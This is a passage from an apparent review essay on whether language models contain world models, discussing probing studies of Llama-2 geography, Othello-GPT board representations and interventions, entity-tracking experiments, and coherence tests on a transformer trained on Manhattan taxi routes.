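The best-known experiment of this kind on ordinary language models is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark took the phrase "world model" as literally as possible and looked for a map inside Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the smaller Pythia models.

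They collected names of places and of things with dates, fed each name to a model, and recorded the activations at its last token. Then they fitted a linear probe on some of the names and tested it on the rest. If A is the table of activations and Y the table of true coordinates or dates, the probe is the matrix of weights V that minimises

‖Y − AV‖² + λ‖V‖²

where the second term penalises large weights, to discourage the probe from memorising. They scored probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

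| Names | Number | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

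Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Most of the New York names are obscure, which probably explains the poor scores there.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran several controls. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network barely helped (0.93 against 0.91 for the world map in the largest model), so the information is available in a simple form. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving it the place name made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy, though putting ten random tokens before the name made it much less accurate. A probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights per coordinate and could memorise a lot, so they also compressed the activations to far fewer numbers. The probe still put places in roughly the right order, but it needed more numbers to get the coordinates right.

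The most important control here tests whether the model represents only which country a place is in. If so, a probe could still produce a respectable map by learning a latitude for each country, but the geography would come from the probe, not the model. Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the true spot than the prediction for the place itself. Lower is better, and chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the figure rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is clearly worse but still far from chance. When they removed whole boroughs of New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak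 evidence that the model had learned the geometry.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reached a more modest conclusion than its publicity suggested. It says that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model" and that a static map is not a dynamic causal one. But none of these controls measures how good a map one could draw from the text without a large network.

### A map from word counts

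Imagine five towns, 10 km apart along a coast road, with a lighthouse at the first and a castle at the last. Local newspapers mention nearby things together more often than distant ones. For each landmark, 800 articles name both it and its own town, and the number halves with every 10 km between landmark and town.

| Town | Articles with the lighthouse | Articles with the castle | True position (km) | Position from counts (km) |
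|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 400 | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Third | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | 100 | 400 | 30 | 28 |
| Fifth | 50 | 800 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose we know where the first, third and fifth towns are. Exactly one linear rule fits all three:

position = 20 + (castle count − lighthouse count) / 37.5

For the second town, the rule gives 20 + (100 − 400)/37.5 = 12 km, and for the fourth it gives 28 km. Both estimates are off by 2 km. No article states a distance, and the rule is as simple as any probe, yet it locates towns it was not fitted on.

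Real text is messier, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that it behaves in much the same way. They start from the assumption that Pᵢⱼ, the probability that words i and j appear near each other, is

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' own frequencies, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places they name, and C is some function of distance. Then they consider static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that older programs such as word2vec compute from co-occurrence alone. They prove that when the places form a regular grid that wraps around at the edges, the main components of these vectors are waves across the map, with the slowest waves first. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight slope, and a coordinate such as latitude is a straight slope.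 So a linear probe can recover it. In two dimensions, a probe needs about four times as many components to halve its squared error.

The American states don't form a grid, but a calculation that used only the distances between them predicted the slow waves fairly well, both in word vectors and in the activations of a large language model. The pattern is also hard to destroy. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of one month's name near another's, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. Likewise, the towns on the coast road didn't have to appear in the same article for their pattern to form.

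These results had precedents before 2023. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replied to Gurnee and Tegmark by pointing to a 2009 map derived from text. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had also compared word2vec with the networks of the time on 3,527 cities. It measured how much a probe's error fell when the probe was given the cities' real coordinates instead of shuffled ones. With a nonlinear probe, the error fell by 67% for word2vec and 59% for the best network. With a linear probe, one network, the large version of BERT, did better than word2vec, with a reduction of 56% compared with 50%. All the maps were poor, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km.

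For this reason Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that it would take more work to show that the Llama-2 map is "learned". This is a good point, but it goes beyond their own condition, which compares activations with the network's input. The input here was a name such as "Caspian Sea", whereas the co-occurrence counts are in the training corpus. A map could be missing from the input and still be easy to extract from the corpus, so whether the network computed the map from its input is a separate question from whether it went beyond simple corpus statistics.

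The same problem arises outside language. Suppose a network receives only the angle of a swinging pendulum at successive moments, and a probe then finds both the angle and the speed in its activations. The difference between two successive angles already gives the approximate speed, so the network may not have discovered any hidden physics. Takens's theorem generalises this. If a system's state has n dimensions, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will, under mild conditions, contain a smooth and reversible image of the whole state. The image may be badly distorted, so a linear readout can still fail. But someone who finds the full dynamics inside a network should check whether a short window of the input already contained them.

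### Three awkward cases

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a network with random weights, if the network is wide enough. In their simulation, a random network about 100 units wide already gave an R² close to 1. So a network can satisfy the bare equation without having learned anything.

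The remedy, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also suggest, is to run the same probe on a random network and compare the results. Kutluozen and colleagues used a probe to read the positions of figures in a scene from a trained image model with 768 activations, and got an R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty for it, which is a worryingly high baseline. They also did the reverse, predicting the activations from the positions. The R² was only 0.18 for the trained model, though this was still far above the random model's 0.02. The positions were easy to read but accounted for a small part of what the activations encoded. They have not yet run this test on language models.

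Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Yet a linear probe could read the board from such a program. Suppose the program marks the matching row with a 1 and every other row with a 0, and we treat these numbers as its activations. The probe has a separate weight for every row, so it can be trained to read off the board, or anything else we like. It fails when tested on rows that were not in its training data, because it has learned nothing about them and can only guess. When Z is large enough, requiring the probe to be linear rules out little, and much of the restriction comes from testing on new cases.

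The third case is a joke by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, which Marcus repeats, that Google Search has a model of physics because its hit counts correlate with physical facts. Suppose more pages contain "the ball fell to the ground" than "the ball fell to the ceiling". Then we can learn which way balls fall with a very simple readout, picking the larger count, so the bare equation holds. But the model is not emergent, because the counts are the search engine's output, and it is not learned in any interesting sense, because the counts are only a tally of the indexed pages. Anyone who thinks Google Search obviously lacks a model of physics should probably require a world model to be both emergent and learned, and then has to apply the same conditions to language models.

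### How much the network adds

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied the corpus comparison to Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. This gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 on places worldwide, depending on the vectors, and between 0.42 and 0.57 on year of death. Activations from the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 gave 0.87 on places and 0.78 on year of death.

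So the network adds a lot both to averaged word vectors and to its own input. A probe on the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to the tokens before any further processing scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on places, so most of the remaining accuracy comes from the later layers. If "learned" is taken literally, the map counts as learned, at least in large part.

Averaged word vectors are a weak baseline, though, because they are the same for every Springfield. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, computed from the words and links around references to each article. These scored 0.79 on places, against about 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same names, and the two were nearly equal on year of death (0.80 and 0.82). The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each already belongs to a specific place or person, while Llama-2 has to infer which one a name refers to.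 The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place names.

R² on a world map is a fairly coarse measure. Someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed the average position of that country's places, would score about 0.96, higher than Llama-2. The median error, which is more informative, was 758 km for Llama-2 and 2,448 km for the article vectors. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35, but predictions from the average word vectors had almost no correlation with it (0.06 for GloVe, a standard set).

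One of Barenholtz's less prominent results favours the world-model side. After removing everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries much better, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the word vectors could still predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, so the network holds some finer geography that the word-vector baseline lacks. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average position. This doesn't prove that there is no map, because the test requires a probe to extrapolate a long way, but a good map should have helped.

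Barenholtz tested nothing larger than the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer work confirms that time and place are still easy to read from the network, but mostly doesn't measure what the network contributes. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They took the difference between the vectors of early and late presidential speeches as a direction for time, and could then put other speeches in roughly the right order without training a probe. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, after extra training on descriptions of places. The probes often did better on models trained without coordinates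 next to the descriptions than on models trained with them. That counts against one shortcut, in which the model ties phrases to printed coordinates, but doesn't address the wider statistics of place names.

A cleaner approach uses a world that the training text can't describe. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used artificial processes that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a letter at each step. An ideal observer who knew the rules could keep a running estimate of the hidden state, called the belief state, such as a 70% chance of the first state, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. The researchers gave six open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, sequences of 20,000 letters with no explanation, and tried to read the belief state from the models' activations.

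Across 40 processes, the best linear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled belief states scored extremely low. Static vectors for the letters F, Q and V could not have produced these scores, because the belief state depends on the sequence. Balcells and colleagues also checked two more mundane explanations, which correspond roughly to the "learned" and "emergent" conditions. For most processes, the activations carried more information about the belief state than one would get from text in which each letter depends only on the one before, but such text gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four families of processes. In two of the families, the belief state could be read more accurately from the activations than from the true probabilities of the next letter. In a third family, those probabilities determine the belief state exactly, so linear probes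 cannot show whether the network tracks the hidden state or only the probabilities.

Both camps can accept all of these measurements. On the bare definition, Llama-2 has a decodable world model of geography, and so does a table of word vectors, though a less accurate one. As with Othello-GPT, a defender of the no-meaning claim can agree without giving up that claim. A defender of world models has to accept that a decent probe score alone doesn't distinguish a large network from methods that nobody credits with understanding.

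The parties can still disagree about how much the network adds to the statistics of the text, but only if they say which statistics they mean. A network's weights are produced from its training text, so if "statistics" covers anything computable from that text, the network adds nothing by definition. Once they name a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word or each Wikipedia article, the question has a numerical answer for each model and subject. For places, R² is about 0.3 to 0.4 higher with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 than with word vectors and about 0.1 higher than with article vectors, and the median error is less than a third as large. The parties could reasonably predict different numbers for the strongest current models.

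## World models as internal states the network uses

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the network does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a case where the activations Z have two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ holds a perfect record of the world, but f₂, the rest of the network, computes the output from Z₂ alone. In their robot vacuum cleaner, Z₁ might hold the robot's position on the floor plan, while the motors respond only to whether something is directly ahead, which Z₂ records. A probe would recover the position, but erasing it from Z₁ would not change the robot's path.

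In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found a real example of a probe reading information that the network did not appear to use. They trained networks of several sizes on transcripts of Othello games. The smallest, with a single layer, picked legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could correctly read roughly nine squares in ten from a one-layer network's activations. But when they changed the activations to match a different board, the moves did not change to fit that board. Networks with four or eight layers did respond to such changes, though not in every layer. In the last two layers of the eight-layer network, the probe was almost perfectly accurate but edits had no effect, perhaps because earlier layers had already determined the move.

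Someone who judges by the probe will say that the one-layer network has a world model, and someone who judges by the moves will deny it, even though they agree about everything the network does.

### Complete and partial causal models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define two kinds of causal world model. In their notation, g reads the model M from the activations Z, and f₂ computes the output Y from the same activations. The model is causally complete if there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that

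f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

So once we know M, nothing else in the activations matters for the output. They think small networks trained on clock arithmetic may meet this condition, but that nobody is likely to find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

The weaker kind concerns only one aspect of the output. Let A be that aspect and h the function that extracts it from Y. The network has a causal world model, possibly an incomplete one, if

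h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

and the aspect actually varies from one input to another.

The neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviewers is a simple example. M is the reviewer's mood, g reads the neuron, and A is the mood, as judged by human readers, of the text the network goes on to write. When the researchers fixed the neuron at zero during generation, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The model is partial because the neuron does not determine the next character. A pleased reviewer could write "great" or "lovely". A later study questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider the study's results unclear.

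The second equation can hold on every ordinary input even if the network doesn't use M. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ both track the reviewer's mood, but f₂ depends only on Z₂. For every real review, Z₁ correctly predicts the mood of the output. The prediction would fail only if Z₁ were positive while Z₂ was negative, which no real review would cause. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing the equation on activations that real inputs don't produce, as an intervention does.

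### Training Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 squares to play on. These squares are Othello-GPT's entire vocabulary. The network has eight layers with 512 activations per move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares are neighbours.

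*Emergent World Representations* describes two training sets, one of about 140,000 games between human players and the other of 20 million games of random legal moves. After training on the random games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on the human games and 93.29% before any training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

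They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% it got wrong on a network with random weights. A probe that was itself a small nonlinear network got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on random weights. They concluded that the probed network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

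### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion within a year in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used a linear probe on the same network, but trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

A little algebra explains why the wording matters so much. Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

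colour = o × t

No weighted sum of o and t reproduces their product, so a linear probe for colour can fail on a network even when another linear probe can read both the owner and the turn perfectly. Storing the board by owner is also sensible, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players and depend only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent.

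The network had not changed between the two papers. Someone who insisted on a linear readout would have denied it a world model in 2022 and granted it one in 2023, only because someone had thought of a better M. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. Nanda and colleagues draw a similar lesson and warn researchers against projecting their own preconceptions onto a network.

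### Editing the board

*Emergent World Representations* tests whether the network uses its internal board by editing it. The paper takes a partial game, chooses one disc to recolour, and adjusts the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the new colour. It does this at several layers in a row, because later layers also draw on earlier, unedited activations and can partly undo a change made at only one layer.

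If the altered board has N legal moves, the test's error is the number of legal moves missing from the network's N most likely moves plus the number of illegal moves among them. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Each row of the table averages 1,000 cases, and the middle column shows the error when the network's original predictions are scored against the altered board.

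| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Recolour a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most impressive. No sequence of legal moves leads to those boards, so the network could not have memorized continuations for them from transcripts of legal games. It still picked almost exactly the moves that the rules allow there.

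*Emergent World Representations* also used these edits to map which squares mattered for a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if the network was predicting the moves of players who wanted to win.

The network's internal board still only partly explains its move predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. But the board still affected the predictions, since editing it in the second half of the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms run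 side by side, and later work describes much of the network as a collection of heuristics.

A successful edit is also limited evidence of what a model normally relies on. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, the direction from which a probe could best read the state affected the output much less than another direction, calculated as the average difference between pairs of contrasting inputs. It adds that a large effect shows only that changing a direction is enough to shift the output, and that the model may also rely on other directions. So the Othello edits show that the board state can change the moves, but not that it is the only thing that normally determines them.

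In 2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the training with seven architectures, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage and often made things worse. After linearly mapping one network's activations to another's, the study found average similarities of about 70% to 97%.

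It seems too generous to call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies offered, as the paper does, because the paper includes no interventions and so cannot show that any of the networks uses the board. The networks in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still produced illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The networks' activations might be similar only because they all encode the same list of moves.

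### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation in philosophy have converged on two main conditions. The information condition requires an internal state to carry reliable information about some feature. The use condition requires that information to guide the system's behaviour, so that changing the state changes the behaviour in a way that fits the state's supposed content. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions.

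A state can meet both conditions and still be incapable of error, and many philosophers think that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose that flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. To say that the frog got it wrong, we need a standard that the state can fail to meet.

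The usual answer is that the standard comes from the state's function. Evolution kept the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is supposed to respond to flies, and responding to a bee is an error. Training can give a network's internal states functions in a similar way, by preserving those that help with the task. The designers' intentions may sometimes confer a function too.

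Millière and Buckner describe how to look for misrepresentation once a theory has supplied the standard of correctness. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and changing the activations to encode "singular" corrects the verb, that is evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. If the probe had decoded "singular", the error would have a different cause.

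Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found errors of this sort in a network trained on routes through Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but in a test with unusually long routes, 8.5% of its rides included an illegal one. Most of the illegal turns happened because activity for wrong intersections interfered with activity for the true one, and removing the interference made such turns much less likely.

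On this view, Othello-GPT is a strong candidate for having a world model. Training selected internal states that lead to legal moves, which they do by matching the board. After an edit, the state no longer matches the board that the moves have produced, so it is wrong by the standard established in training. Millière and Buckner call the network an apparently paradigmatic case of a world model in a minimal sense, which requires a structure-preserving representation that the system's success depends on.

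The function condition, though, has the odd consequence that whether a network represents anything can depend on its history. If somebody typed random numbers into a computer and happened to reproduce Othello-GPT's weights, every probe and edit would give the same result as before. But nothing would have selected the states for any function, so on a strict version of the theory they would represent nothing. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment on a network and still disagree about whether it represents the board, because only one of them thinks its history matters. The use condition is enough for predicting what the network will do next.

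### From a board game to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is not a language model in the usual sense, and findings about it extend to chatbots only if networks trained on general text also form and use internal states that represent the situations the text describes. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. In a random game of Othello, the board completely determines which moves can come next, so training rewards a network for tracking the whole board at every step. Othello-GPT was also trained on 20 million games, all with the same board and rules. General text, by contrast, covers a vast range of situations, most of them briefly, and a network can often predict the next word without tracking much of the situation. Millière and Buckner call it controversial to extend the Othello-GPT findings to real language models.

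Some of the evidence for the premise is fairly direct. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity for "Texas" appeared inside it before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that activity with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model used the state to find the capital, rather than only associating "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

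*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar effect for positions in space in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Inserting the activations for a different spatial state, mainly in the middle layers, moved the answers towards that state. Removing the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 29% on orientation questions and by 14.5% on navigation instructions, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

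Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, ran a more revealing test on 11 open models with up to about 70 billion weights. One prompt describes Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol. A second describes Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers ran both prompts, replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those from "Eve", and asked the model about the resulting family.

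If the model had stored the fact "has mother Daisy" at Eve's name, it should have carried Daisy over as Eve's mother. Instead it answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and Eve's daughter were Carol. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, although the second half of the first prompt still named Beth. Qin and colleagues infer that the activations at a name are roughly a sum of two parts:

activations(name, role) ≈ identity(name) + position(role)

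This predicts that the difference between two roles should be the same whoever fills them. The researchers computed that difference from other prompts, added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's, and the model then answered as if the two people had swapped roles. Models with more than about ten billion weights could also handle families whose members had random three-letter names, so their answers didn't depend on familiar associations between names.

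These states fit the partial causal definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would call them local world models because each applies only to a limited range of situations. They suspect that a general-purpose system has no broader world model.

But a language model doesn't seem to keep a running record of a described situation the way Othello-GPT keeps a board. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects going in and out of seven boxes. They probed CodeLlama-13B's activations just before the answer. Probes that tested whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). Probes that tested which box each object was in, regardless of the question, were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the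 model gathers the relevant facts when the question comes, rather than updating the whole scene sentence by sentence.

The Othello case calls for caution here, since a linear probe once failed to find a board that the network did represent. But interventions support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told four models that Box R held a rabbit and Box S a sock, then had the boxes swap contents and asked what was in Box R. The models worked out at the end that R now meant S and retrieved "sock" from the original sentence, rather than from an entry for Box R updated at the swap. In a Gemma model with nine billion weights, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Qin and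 colleagues likewise found that models mostly store family relations as separate links and combine them when a question requires it.

This way of working causes recognisable mistakes. When a text describes an object being removed from a box, the models in Tang and colleagues' study attach a tag to the object that makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. The researchers used this to predict new kinds of failure, confirmed the predictions, and partly fixed the failures by cancelling the tag.

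The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than the Othello analogy suggests. At least in the tasks researchers have tested, language models use internal states that correspond to what a text describes, but they often assemble these states on demand. Anyone who requires a world model to be a single, continuously updated picture of the scene can accept these results and still deny that language models have one.

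### Which parrot claims fail

The memorization claim is false for Othello-GPT, which predicted legal moves in games it had never seen and for board positions that cannot occur in any game.

The surface-statistics claim also fails for Othello-GPT, at least through most of a game. Its moves depend on a state that never appears in its input, and they follow that state even when it conflicts with the moves in the input. For language models, the claim fails on the tested questions about families, boxes and places. Surface patterns may still explain most of a chatbot's output. Nobody has shown that they do, but tests on a few dozen kinds of prompt don't rule it out.

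If Bender and her co-authors meant internal states when they denied that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world, they were wrong about the models in these experiments.

None of the experiments addresses the no-meaning claim about communicative intent. Whether they show access to meaning is less clear. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* presents its results as a counterexample to the view that a system trained on a single kind of data cannot connect symbols to what they stand for. The results are a counterexample only under a theory of content in which tracking and using a state is enough for that connection. Even then, Othello-GPT connects symbols to an abstract game, since a program generated the random games without any physical discs.

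Anyone who accepts the function condition must also show that training gave a language model's states the function of tracking the world and not just the text. Millière and Buckner think next-token prediction seems on its face unsuited to this. But Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that later training on human preferences can give states this function, because it rewards factually accurate answers.

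## World models as coherent knowledge of what would happen

Suppose two taxis leave different corners of Manhattan for the same address, and their routes meet at an intersection on the way. From there, the same turns are open to both drivers, as anyone with a street map would know. But a network that predicts the next turn from the list of earlier turns receives a different list for each taxi. It might continue the two routes differently even if a probe could read the right intersection from its activations in both cases.

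A network with a coherent world model treats histories that lead to the same state alike and distinguishes histories that lead to different states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into tests that use only a model's outputs, not its activations.

### A player with no information about the board

Vafa and colleagues assume that the world being modeled is a deterministic finite automaton. It has finitely many states, and each token takes it from one state to exactly one next state. Tokens that break the rules lead to a rejecting state, from which nothing can follow. Board games fit this description, and so does a taxi driving through a city. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, the tokens are compass directions, and "north" breaks the rules wherever no street runs north.

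Let L_W(q) be the set of token sequences that the rules allow from state q, and let L_m(s) be the set that a model m could produce after a history s. (A network gives every token some probability, so in practice a token counts as possible only above a threshold, here 0.01.) The model recovers the world exactly if

L_m(s) = L_W(q)

for every state q and every history s that leads to it.

They prove that a model meets this condition if and only if it always gets the set of legal next tokens right. The proof applies only to perfect scores. A model with a nearly perfect score can still fall far short of the condition, so the proof doesn't justify checking only next tokens, as earlier studies of board games had done.

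Their example is a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns with room for n discs each, and they carry on until the board is full. Consider a program that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It can go wrong only when a column is full. With n = 1,000, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so there are 1001⁷ possible boards, and 1000⁷ of them have no full column. The share of boards on which every one of the program's predictions is legal is therefore

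(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The program scores over 99% without any information about the position.

A better test has to check sequences longer than one move. Two Connect-4 boards might be identical except that the first column has room for two more discs on one and three on the other. The legal next moves are the same, but a player can drop three more discs into that column only on the second board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other. Such a sequence may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest one has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards.

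The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. It samples continuations from the model after the first history and checks that the model also accepts them after the second. The distinction test uses two different states. Its recall is the share of the shortest truly distinguishing sequences that the model also treats as distinguishing, and its precision is the share of the model's distinguishing sequences that actually distinguish the states. Both tests are necessary. The program that ignores the Connect-4 board passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all boards alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

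### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, and 91 million random walks. To compute the noisy paths, they randomly changed the lengths of streets to imitate traffic. They trained networks with up to 1.5 billion weights from scratch on each set. Each training sequence contained only the labels of the origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions.

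| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three trained networks did very well on the two older tests in the first columns. The one trained on shortest paths also found the shortest possible route for 97% of trips that were not in its training data, yet it passed the compression test for only a tenth of states. The random-walk network told states apart very well but often continued differently from the same state. Its compression score was perfect when the researchers compared only single next turns, but fell to 0.50 when they followed longer continuations.

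The score of 0.50 shows that the network contradicts itself, but it may do so rarely. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a pair failed if a single turn in any of them fell below the threshold. If each continuation had 50 turns and the network contradicted itself on one turn in 2,000, the chance of passing would be (1 − 1/2000)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 47%.

Some of the low scores in the first two rows may also reflect knowledge of efficient driving rather than ignorance of the streets. A legal turn that leads away from the destination hardly ever appears in shortest paths, so a network that had learned its task well should give that turn a very low probability. The tests then count the turn as impossible according to the network.

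The researchers wrote an algorithm to reconstruct the map implied by a network's routes. It used the real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route required one. They applied it to 6,400 routes that the random-walk network gave between randomly chosen places, about a fifth of which contained a mistake. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, which gave a map much closer to the real one.

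So the network's mistakes were systematic, but a bad map is only one possible cause. Interference between intersections, which Beckmann and colleagues found in their own Manhattan network, would also cause systematic errors. A network could contain a fairly good map and still use it incorrectly in the same places every time.

The most practical test used detours. While a network was producing a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always keeping the destination reachable. The shortest-path network completed 99% of routes with no detours, 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, and 6% when the chance was 10%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68, so roughly a third of routes would have had a detour at the 1% setting. The drop at that setting is about what we would expect if a single detour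 nearly always ruined the route. Knowledge of efficient driving doesn't explain these failures, because the network didn't find even an inefficient legal route.

The random-walk network did far better, completing 97% of routes when random legal turns replaced half of its choices and 74% when they replaced three quarters. Its training data contained many pointless turns, so it had practice recovering from them.

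### The same tests on Othello-GPT

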